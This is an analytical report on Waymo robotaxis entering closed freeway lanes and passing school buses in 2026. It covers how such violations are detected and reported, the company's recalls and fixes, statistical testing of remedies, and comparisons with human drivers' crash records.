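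Lowering the limit to 5% would help, and it would be less disruptive than making the car avoid every such lane. At that level, about 19 of every 20 questions would concern an open lane, but each might take an agent only a few seconds. The car would also have to ask early, because if an answer takes 10 seconds, a car at 65 mph travels about 950 feet while it waits, which is longer than the taper in the textbook closure.

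Having people watch every ride would not depend on the car flagging a problem, but it would be very hard to do well because few people could stay alert for errors this rare. At the invented rate of 5 serious errors in 500,000 trips, with each trip lasting 15 minutes, a person watching one car at a time would see an error about once every 25,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work.

A crash alerts staff much more reliably than a drive past a road crew does. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach them in about 100 milliseconds, so even a bump in a parking lot can get a person's attention sooner. Waymo's June remedy also enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" after a car enters a freeway construction zone. In its report to NHTSA, the company does not specify what triggers this help. If the car must first recognise the zone, the cars that fail to recognise it still won't get help,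 though they need it most.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this case to cast doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

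That claim is more convincing for physical dangers than for restrictions. In a video Waymo cites, a car delayed taking a suggested path because its sensors had detected a cyclist about to enter it. But when a car asks an agent whether a lane is closed, its own evidence is usually inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. For example, if the car initially puts the chance that the lane is open at 50% and treats agents as right 95% of the time, a mistaken "open" raises that estimate to 95%.

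Markey's office asks whether the agent in the school-bus case held a US driver's licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. Waymo trains them on the road rules where its cars drive and leaves the most complex tasks to US staff. A US licence might help an agent who doesn't know the rule, but it would not help if the agent's view of the stop arm were blocked.

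It is unclear how often agents give wrong answers, because all seven companies refused to disclose even how often staff intervene, according to Markey's office. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could check a sample of its agents' answers against what the car recorded afterwards.

### Searching the recordings

An operator can also search its cars' recordings after the trip, most easily for abrupt movement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) proposed a definition of hard braking for cars in testing. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

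A search like this finds many near misses but few entries into closed lanes. The firm braking assumed in earlier examples is about 4.6 metres per second squared, which is below the threshold, so the search would miss even a car that braked that hard after passing the cones. It would also miss a car that drove smoothly between the cones and sped up, as Elliot Slade described, because that car would not brake at all.

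Operators could search more directly for rule breaches, such as any path that crosses a row of cones after a taper or runs against a lane's mapped direction for more than a few seconds. The search rules can be cruder than those in the car because someone can review each result before anyone acts on it. At five minutes each, reviewing the 500 false alarms and 5 real ones from the earlier example would take one person about 42 hours a week.

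The search can also use evidence that arrived too late for the car to act on. By the end of a drive through a closed lane, the cameras have recorded the cones up close, the workers beyond them and the sign marking the end of the roadworks. Software with no time limit can use all of this to reconstruct which lanes were closed, then flag any trip where the car's own estimate was very different. Similarly, if a road agency publishes a closure notice at 6 a.m., the operator can use it to choose which recordings to check from cars that drove past at midnight.

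However, reconstructing a drive afterward doesn't reveal every error. If the reconstruction software was trained on the same examples as the car's software, it may also mistake a row of cones closing a lane for a divider between open lanes. A search for differences between their outputs would then miss the error. A search based on the stored map would also miss wrong-way driving in a lane whose direction had changed since the map was last updated.

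### Passengers, police and other people's cameras

People outside the company can notice an error that no part of the software detected. Their reports rarely explain the cause, but the operator needs only a time and place to find the recording.

Passengers are often the first to notice a violation. Slade said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026). But the Waymo that drove into oncoming lanes in Phoenix in 2024 had no passengers, and a passenger looking at a phone may not notice when the car quietly enters a closed lane.

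In the recording of the Phoenix case that Putman describes, the police officer told Waymo's support worker, "Your car here drove into oncoming lanes of traffic." CBS News reports that since July 2026 California has required companies to respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Road crews are closest to the danger, but when a car passes at 65 mph, they have little time to note which car it was.

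Bystanders' videos have also filled gaps in official data, including in NHTSA's 2024 list of Waymo incidents. Bystanders are more likely to film dramatic errors and errors on busy streets, and there may be nobody to film a car that enters an empty closed lane at 2 a.m.

Cameras on school buses are more systematic, because they can record vehicles that pass a stopped bus without anyone deciding to film. They also record human drivers on the same routes, so a school district could compare them with self-driving cars. A fair comparison would also require a count of the vehicles that stopped, which a system that saves only violations doesn't provide. These cameras detect only one kind of violation, and no equivalent cameras cover every coned-off area.

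### Why federal crash data miss these errors

The minor collision in Austin led to a federal report because NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes. The 11 closed-lane entries that Waymo disclosed in November 2026 involved no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times, so the order did not require crash reports for them. A near miss with a road worker would be missing from the crash data for the same reason.

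There is a good case for starting mandatory reporting with crashes. They are relatively easy to define, whereas a company would have to decide whether crossing the centre line to pass a parked truck was a violation. If companies had to report every violation, those that search hardest could also look worse because they would find more. Regulators could reduce this problem by defining a few serious events narrowly, such as entering a coned-off freeway lane, and requiring companies to report how they search for them.

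NHTSA can obtain other records by opening an investigation, but it has to suspect a problem first. Most of the reports it collected in its first Waymo investigation involved no crash.

A recall filing can also reveal violations that did not involve a crash, but only after the company decides there is a safety defect. Waymo's first report on the freeway entries came 67 days after the first entry in Phoenix and 30 days after those in the Bay Area. Waymo wrote in its report to NHTSA that it restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events", but it did not list the others.

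### California's notices of noncompliance

Until July 2026, California police had no proper way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because a citation had to go to a licensed person. Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) recalls a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno. Since 1 July, officers can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

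1. An officer observes an alleged traffic violation and may tell the car's remote operator that a notice will follow.
2. The officer leaves the notice where the car keeps its registration papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's listed address.
3. The manufacturer sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving appeared to put others at risk.
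4. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates if necessary.

A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The penalty matters because the DMV relies on the accused company to pass on the notice. It would be safer if the police also sent a copy to the DMV, which could then check for missing notices.

The procedure makes it more likely that a violation seen by police reaches both the operator and the regulator, but it doesn't help with violations that no officer sees. The DMV's memo doesn't include the number of notices issued. Even a published count would partly reflect where police patrol. If police issued a hundred notices in San Francisco and ten in Los Angeles, the cars might be driving worse in San Francisco, or more officers there might know about the form.

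California's other data have gaps too. The state used to rely on disengagement reports, which record when a test car's automated driving is switched off because of a failure or for safety. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* says these reports are not required for cars operating under deployment permits, which cover Waymo's commercial service. Under the 2026 rules, the state collects data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If a car drives smoothly through a closed lane unseen by police, its miles are counted, but the error doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

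### What was public in autumn 2026

Most of the 11 autumn entries apparently became public only through the recall that Waymo filed on 19 November. Rivers reports that three of them happened on 9 November, after the eight already described. Chen (2026) notes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that the DMV had banned Waymo from the state's freeways before the recall. The DMV explained the ban by citing the three entries near Burlingame and the car that tried to pass the traffic break.

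That accounts for three of the 11, or four if Waymo's total includes the traffic break. The other seven or eight may have appeared in a local report or a video, so the number that went unreported is uncertain. But if Waymo's list is complete, anyone relying on the DMV's examples would have known of only about a third of the entries.

### From incidents to a rate

To calculate a violation rate, operators need a reasonably complete count of violations and a count of the opportunities to commit them. Most of these ways of finding out about violations don't provide both.

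| Route | What it can measure | What is missing for a violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Requests per mile or per trip | Errors the car didn't notice |
| Log searches | Violations per closure passed | An estimate of what the search missed |
| Passengers, police calls and videos | Individual cases | Unreported cases and the number of opportunities |
| School-bus cameras | Illegal passes on equipped buses | The number of vehicles that stopped |
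| Federal crash reports | Crashes per mile, with mileage data | Violations without a crash |
| California's notices | Notices per mile | Violations that police didn't see |

Only log searches could provide a rate for most kinds of violation, and the operator controls them. It can estimate how many violations it misses by comparing its results with outside reports. If the log search finds *a* violations, outsiders report *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then

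estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose the search finds 40 closed-lane entries and outsiders report 10, 8 of which the search also found. The search found 80% of the outsiders' cases, so the estimated total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. The true total is probably higher, because the method assumes the two lists are independent, but dramatic entries are more likely to appear on both. An operator could also test the search by adding 100 simulated entries to the recordings and counting how many it finds.

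The number of closures the fleet passed matters just as much. Eleven entries would be a rate of 1.1% if the fleet had passed 1,000 freeway closures in those weeks, and 0.011% if it had passed 100,000. Miles driven are a poor substitute for this number, because a fleet could halve its entries per mile just by driving more on roads without work zones.

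## How operators correct the failures, and whether the fixes hold

An operator that learns of a violation can restrict where and when its cars drive, change their maps and routes, change their software, or change what its staff do. Waymo used all four in 2026, and its cars were still driving into closed freeway lanes in November.

### Four kinds of correction

Restricting where cars drive is usually the fastest correction. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the seven Bay Area entries of 18 May and restricted freeway driving until the company could find and address the causes. The cars needed no new ability, because the stored map already identifies freeways and the route search can leave them out. Banning only closed lanes would lose Waymo much less business, but the cars would have to recognise the closures to obey the ban. Restrictions therefore tend to be broad. Engadget's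 *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing the freeways could significantly change the length and cost of rides.

An operator can also restrict driving by time of day, which requires knowing only the time and date. After Waymos repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district asked the company to stop driving during the usual pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to.

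Map and route changes work well when the operator knows where the problem is, so they can help with roads that often flood but not with a road that floods for the first time. Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy after its cars drove into flooded lanes, and every affected car had both changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. But in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

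A software update can remove the cause of an error on every road, including roads that nobody has listed. It takes longer, because engineers have to find the cause, write a change and test it. The time between the first known event and the last car's update was 56 days for the school-bus defect of 2025 and 42 days for the Bay Area entries. Both times, Waymo spread the installation over about two weeks. A gradual rollout limits the harm if the new version has its own fault, but it leaves the old fault in some cars for longer.

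Staff can start checking road agencies' closure notices right away, but they have to repeat the check every night and will miss any closure that nobody announced.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict where or when cars drive | About a day | The whole fleet, on the chosen roads or at the chosen times | Stops many trips that would have gone well |
| Change maps or routes | Perhaps hours, once the location is known | The whole fleet, at the listed places | Misses unlisted places |
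| Change software | Six to eight weeks in two Waymo cases | The whole fleet, everywhere | May miss the cause or add a new error |
| Change staff procedures | Hours to weeks, depending on training | Only the cases that reach staff | Depends on people repeating the step correctly |

The speeds for maps and staff are rough estimates, since Waymo has not published its own.

Waymo can update every car in its fleet because it owns them all. In an ordinary recall, some owners never bring their cars in, but all of Waymo's recalled cars had the June software within two weeks.

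### Waymo's two committees

According to Waymo's recall reports, the company's Field Safety Committee reviews incidents, restricts driving and approves urgent software changes, and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

The repair can therefore come before the recall. In the school-bus case, the committee approved an urgent update on 30 October 2025, and every car had it by 17 November. According to NHTSA, the Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Comparing the cars with human drivers is more useful for judging how dangerous the defect was than for deciding whether it existed.

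In the freeway case, the committee restricted driving after the Phoenix entries in April, until Waymo had made operational changes. The Bay Area entries show that these changes weren't enough to protect the whole fleet. They don't prove that the changes failed, because Waymo didn't say when it lifted the restrictions or whether they had ever applied outside Phoenix. The Safety Board looked at the issue on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June, seven weeks after the committee's first review.

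Philip Koopman writes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that this record casts doubt on how Waymo validates its quick fixes. He also asks why the company didn't file recalls for them from the start, and whether it reports them to NHTSA at all. Waymo could have filed while still restricting the cars at once to protect people. An earlier filing would have let outsiders examine the April measures before the Bay Area entries.

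### The remedy of June 2026

The first version of Waymo's report on recall 26E035 described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July, which NHTSA published, lists six parts:

1. The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
2. It gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
3. It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.
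4. It responds better to emergency vehicles in the same circumstances.
5. Operational changes better identify planned construction zones and reduce the risk of entering them.
6. Further operational changes allow more remote assistance if a car does enter one.

The first, second and fifth parts are meant to keep cars out of closed areas, and the others limit the harm once a car has entered one. If a car still fails to recognise a closure, only the fifth part could keep it out.

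Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. It reported that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Engadget puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says the return started in Phoenix on 29 July. The June and July dates could both be right if Waymo first sent cars onto freeways without paying passengers, although the company hasn't confirmed this. The June date is better evidence of when the cars returned because it comes from a filing to a regulator.

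### From the October entries to recall 26E086

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars driverless Waymos from freeways |
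| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo announces a national freeway pause |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |
| 30 November | Rivers reports that Waymo is still working on a remedy |

The three Burlingame entries are probably not the three that Waymo dated to 9 November. In The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November and the traffic break to the following day. That would put Burlingame among Waymo's first eight entries. However, the DMV issued its ban two days after the 9 November entries, and press accounts of its reasons don't mention those entries, which counts against this reading. They may have happened outside California, or the DMV may not have known about them yet. One of the dates could also be wrong, in which case the two groups of three would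 be the same cars.

If the dates are right, Waymo also responded more slowly than it had in May. Its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes four days after Burlingame, whereas in May its committee met the next day and then restricted freeway driving. According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents came "despite a prior restriction" and after the corrective actions that followed the May entries. It is unclear which restriction the DMV meant.

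The ban covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing, and has no end date. Freedom Bunker reports that the DMV could single out freeways because rules it adopted on 28 April allow targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. Waymo can therefore keep running on surface streets, and the ban doesn't cover cars with a human driver. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The reported conditions don't include a measurable threshold, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without error.

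Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets as well. Potter lists the five affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. He quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept when three cars made the same error on the same day near Burlingame, as seven had in the Bay Area in May.

Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers describes the freeway pause as its remedy for now. The Straits Times reports that Waymo said the defect arises in "unusual circumstances". Waymo may be right that each layout was unusual, but a fleet this large will keep encountering such layouts.

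### Whether the June remedy failed

The June remedy did not stop cars from entering closed lanes, but they may have done so at a smaller share of the closures they passed. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn. If the fleet passed three times as many closures in autumn, the failure rate would have fallen by about 70%.

The cars probably did pass more work zones, because Waymo expanded its service area in California in August and added freeway rides in Austin in September. Wilkins reported that some of the autumn entries involved sixth-generation systems. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, so those entries aren't direct evidence that the update failed on cars that received it.

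The lack of recorded entries in summer is harder to explain. At the autumn rate, the fleet would have had about 27 entries between 25 June and the end of September, or about 18 if the cars only returned on 29 July. The accounts of the November recall include none from those months. Perhaps the cars did much less freeway driving in summer, or perhaps Waymo began its list on 1 October for some other reason. A later software release may also have weakened the repair. The school-bus defect had appeared that way, when a change to prediction exposed a problem with priorities. Engineers could check this by running the June and October software on the same recordings of closed lanes.

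According to Tiền Phong's account of the November filing, the eight cars failed to identify closed lanes correctly. This suggests that the first part of the remedy is the weak one. If so, raising the priority of construction zones further would do little good.

### A year after the school-bus fix

Waymo's school-bus fix has a longer record. The company finished installing it on 17 November 2025, after what it called "successful validation". Austin's school district reported five violations that November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the November cases may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but the December case came two weeks after installation finished. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining two more Austin incidents, from 12 and 14 January 2026.

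On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public notice, and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

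A fix can lower the rate of incidents even if most of them happen after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query came nearly a year after that. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 in the 36 school weeks that followed. The rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7, a drop of more than 60%. If the fleet was growing, the drop per school bus encountered would be larger still.

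Cars that keep passing school buses have not been fully repaired. The later incidents may have other causes, such as a remote agent's wrong answer in the case the NTSB examined. NHTSA's query covers both what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy is adequate.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but citations miss some incidents. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A count of illegal passes per thousand stopped buses, before and after the update, would show much more clearly whether the fix worked.

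### How engineers test a fix

Engineers can test new software in four main ways before they trust it without a driver.

The cheapest way to test a fix is to replay logs, feeding the new software the sensor data from an old drive. With a recording of a car entering a closed work zone in the Bay Area, operators can check whether the new version recognises the closure and how many metres before the cones it does so. But as in other tests on recordings, the car's choices can't change what happens next.

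Simulation solves that problem by generating the scene as the car moves. Engineers can start from one real entry into a work zone and produce thousands of versions in a day by varying the gap between cones, the light, the car's speed and the braking of the vehicle ahead. But if the simulated cones are cleaner than real ones, or every simulated closure has an arrow board, the software may pass in simulation and fail on the road.

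On a closed track, the car uses its real sensors and brakes among real cones, and nobody is in danger if it enters the wrong lane. But testing this way is slow. If each run takes 20 minutes, including resetting the cones, a team can do 24 runs in an eight-hour day, so 3,000 runs would take 125 days.

The last step is supervised driving on public roads, with a trained person at the wheel. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue this testing on freeways during the ban. The car then encounters closures that its engineers did not set up. But the driver will normally take over before the car reaches the cones, so engineers have to work out whether it would have entered the closure. If they exclude these takeovers, they will miss the failures they are looking for. A cautious rule is to count every takeover near a closure as a failure unless a simulation shows that the car would have stayed out.

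All four methods can show that a fix doesn't work. If the new software still drives into the closure from 18 May, engineers should not release it. Avoiding the closure is much weaker evidence that the fix works, because engineers wrote the fix knowing about that closure. The software may have learned only that seven particular stretches of road were closed, or engineers may have tuned a threshold until the software handled all the known cases correctly.

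They can reduce this problem by withholding some cases from the people who write the fix and using them only for the final test. But the spring list has only 13 entries, so few can be withheld. Even if all 13 had been new to those people and unrelated to each other, passing all of them would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 20%.

### The rule of three

Suppose the new software has a failure rate *p*, so that it enters a closed lane in a fraction *p* of the closures it meets. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is

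(1 − *p*)^*n*

To rule out a given failure rate at 95% confidence, engineers need enough clean encounters that this chance falls to 5%. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule of three gives 3,000 clean encounters, close to the exact figure of 2,995.

If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a run of 3,000 without a failure would happen at most about 5% of the time. The probability that the fix works also depends on how likely it was to work before the test, so such a run doesn't make it 95%. Cars entered closed lanes after both the April changes and the June remedy, so a third fix deserves less trust before testing.

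A single failure raises the number of encounters needed:

| Failures during the test | Encounters needed to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |

Engineers should choose the length of the test in advance. If they keep revising the software and restarting the test after each failure, a bad version will eventually pass by luck. If ten versions each fail once in 1,000 encounters on average, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will complete 3,000 encounters without a failure.

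The test can also reject a good fix. Software that fails once in 2,000 encounters comfortably meets the standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good fixes without passing more bad ones.

### Why 3,000 clean encounters may not be enough

A large fleet meets so many closures that even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can produce frequent errors. In the earlier invented example, 2,000 trips a week passed a closed freeway lane. At 1 in 1,000, that fleet would have two entries a week, which is about what Waymo reported in the autumn. Limiting it to one entry a year would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take 300,000 encounters without a failure. Fifty supervised cars, each passing four closures a night, would collect 3,000 encounters in 15 nights but would need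 more than four years for 300,000.

The encounters also have to differ. Suppose the 3,000 are 50 passes at each of 60 closures. If the layout of the site determines whether the software fails, the 50 passes at one site mostly repeat a single result. The test then amounts to about 60 encounters, and the rule of three supports only a claim that the software fails at fewer than 1 site in 20. Waymo's clusters of entries suggest that sites matter a great deal. Engineers should therefore count closures as well as passes, and include different cities, road crews and hours of the night.

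A clean record also applies only to the software version that produced it, so strictly the count restarts with each release. That would make frequent updates impossible, so engineers have to judge which earlier results still apply. A change to the cabin's route display shouldn't affect how the car handles cones, but a change to predictions might, as happened with school buses.

Because testing before release can't rule out failures this rare, an operator also has to monitor its cars after they return to service. It could bring back a small number of freeway cars first, check their recordings of every closure, and add more only while the cars keep handling closures correctly. Starting in the daytime, when fewer crews close lanes, would protect workers, but a month of daytime driving without errors might include hardly any closures. The operator would still need supervised cars at night to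 find out whether the fix worked.

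## How much these violations weigh against a good crash record

The argument that these violations matter little rests mainly on the fact that a fleet can keep entering closed lanes and still injure fewer people than human drivers would over the same distance. Driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than people do, the closed-lane entries injured nobody, and people also drive into work zones and onto the wrong side of the road. On this view, restricting the cars would shift more trips to human drivers and cause more injuries than it prevented. Potter notes that Waymo has relied on its safety record in earlier disputes.

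### What the crash record covers

Waymo's latest figures, published on 24 September 2026, cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. Its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers were, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo compares its cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas. It gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate.

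That correction accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. In Waymo's data to March 2026, its cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against a corrected human rate of 3.91. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.66, and Waymo's would still be 73% lower.

Some of this work has passed peer review. A study of 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a later study that also matched Waymo and human driving by hour and day of the week. Human crash rates rise sharply after midnight, and Waymo's cars do about four times as much of their driving overnight as people do. Earlier comparisons didn't account for this, so they probably understated Waymo's advantage. Over 127 million miles, the later study found 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, with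 53% of that reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

The human group also includes old cars, which could make Waymo look safer by comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

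Waymo took part in all of these studies. The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts note the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo, which matters particularly for wrong-way driving. If an oncoming driver swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit a parked car, the crash would not count. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but it misses some of the harm that a car in the wrong lane can do.

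The first premise is therefore well supported for injuries on city streets but not yet established for deaths. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

### The missing freeway comparison

All 24 entries into closed lanes that Waymo reported in 2026 involved freeways or their ramps, but its safety comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it leaves out freeways because it has "limited miles on freeways". It doesn't publish the share of its miles driven on freeways, but that share is probably small, since its cars began carrying passengers there only in November 2025 and stopped for part of 2026.

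A good record on surface streets is some evidence of safety on freeways, because the same software detects people and brakes for them. But Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann told reporters that critical events are less frequent on freeways, which makes it harder to expose the software to them, according to EVMagz. Human drivers are also harder to outperform on freeways. Across 50 US urban areas, their rate of involvement in fatal crashes was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, Awan reports.

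On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 0.23 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. If the ratio of 2.3 also holds for these crashes, the human freeway rate is about 0.1 per million miles. Waymo would then need to drive roughly 30 million freeway miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. One such crash would raise the requirement to about 47 million miles.

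### Twenty-four entries without a collision

Waymo said that the 11 autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, and accounts of the June recall mention none from the 13 spring entries. This is good evidence that most entries end harmlessly, but much weaker evidence that almost all do.

The formula for clean test encounters also applies here. If the entries are independent, 24 entries without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 12% per entry (one in eight or nine) at 95% confidence.

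In autumn, Waymo's cars made 11 entries in 40 days, a pace of about 100 a year. The collision rates that fit the clean record would have very different consequences at that pace:

| Chance of a collision per entry | Chance of 24 clean entries | Collisions a year at the autumn pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 79% | 1 |
| 5% | 29% | 5 |
| 12% | 5% | 12 |

The entries came in clusters, so they weren't independent, which weakens the evidence further. Counting each day as one test leaves at most ten tests, assuming the three Burlingame entries are among the eight that Waymo dated between 1 October and 6 November. The upper limit then rises to about 26%.

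The true figure may well be much lower. A person who drives through a row of cones may be drunk or asleep, and may not react to a worker either. A Waymo that fails to recognise the closure can still detect the worker and brake, much as Elliot Slade's car reportedly steered around trucks. But this protects workers less at higher speeds. According to the June filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, cars "may enter and drive at speed". At 65 mph a car needs about 300 feet to stop, and a worker can step out from behind a paving machine much closer than that.

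### What human drivers do in the same places

Human drivers also enter closed roads. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard that when one of its cars drove into the coned-off ramp in San Francisco in 2024, human drivers followed it. The argument depends on how often people do this compared with driverless cars.

National casualty figures don't show how often drivers enter closed lanes. Ghosh and colleagues cite 954 deaths and 42,151 injuries in US work zones in 2021, and Sahu and colleagues cite 891 deaths in 2022. These figures count people killed or injured in crashes, so they leave out every driver who entered a closed lane and hit nothing. They may also include many crashes in which nobody entered a closed lane. A work zone officially starts at the first warning sign, so a rear-end collision in the queue before the closure can count.

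The death rate also can't show whether driverless cars are safer in work zones. Sahu and colleagues put it at about one death per 4 billion vehicle miles, which is roughly 891 deaths spread over all US driving. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.07 work-zone deaths over Waymo's 270 million miles. A fleet that drove exactly as people do would have a 93% chance of no such deaths, so a record of zero would be almost no evidence that driverless cars are safer.

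A useful comparison would divide the number of vehicles that entered a closure by the number that passed it. Suppose 20,000 human drivers and 100 Waymos pass one closure in a night, and two human drivers and one Waymo drive into it. The human drivers made more errors, but their rate is 1 in 10,000 and Waymo's is 1 in 100. None of the figures Waymo has published about its entries allows this calculation.

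For wrong-way driving, the closest published comparison is of head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed. Through March 2026, Waymo's cars had 8, and human drivers would be expected to have 11 over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 70% lower than the human rate to about 40% higher. The difference was much larger at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 11 airbag crashes and human drivers would be expected to have 206.

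The 8 head-on crashes are a reason not to assume that the large overall reduction applies to the type of crash that wrong-way driving most directly causes. They don't show that Waymos often drive against traffic, because in some head-on crashes the other driver will have crossed the line.

### What a freeway ban gives up

Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that regulators should leave the service unrestricted. California's freeway ban still allows Waymo's cars on the streets where their good crash record comes from. Waymo's estimate that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes is an argument against shutting down the whole service, which the state hasn't done.

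The ban could lead to more serious crashes if riders switch to human drivers on the freeway. Suppose the fleet would otherwise drive 50 million freeway miles a year. At the rough rate above, human drivers would have about five serious crashes over those miles. If Waymo avoided 95% of them, as it does on surface streets, the ban would cause nearly five serious crashes a year. It would also prevent about 100 closed-lane entries. The two effects would balance if about 5% of those entries ended in a serious crash.

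The 24 clean entries are compatible with figures well above and well below 5%, so we can't tell from them whether the ban prevents more injuries than it causes. The mileage is invented, and the calculation assumes that every rider switches to a human driver. Some will take a slower Waymo trip on surface streets instead, which would reduce the number of injuries the ban causes.

### The case for treating the entries as serious

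An injury total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Unlike Waymo passengers, road workers don't choose the risk or benefit from the trip. Transport unions and road workers' associations have renewed their warnings about driverless cars near maintenance crews, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). They argue that visual communication with a driver often prevents incidents there.

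Road workers didn't agree to be endangered by drunk or distracted drivers either, so their lack of consent doesn't by itself make driverless cars worse. If the cars entered closures less often than human drivers and hit fewer workers, most crews would presumably prefer them. But until someone measures those rates, workers are being asked to accept a new risk based on a record from other roads. Their present risk is also hard to judge from the casualty figures. Of the 891 people killed in 2022, 742 were drivers or passengers and 145 were pedestrians or cyclists, but the breakdown doesn't identify road workers.

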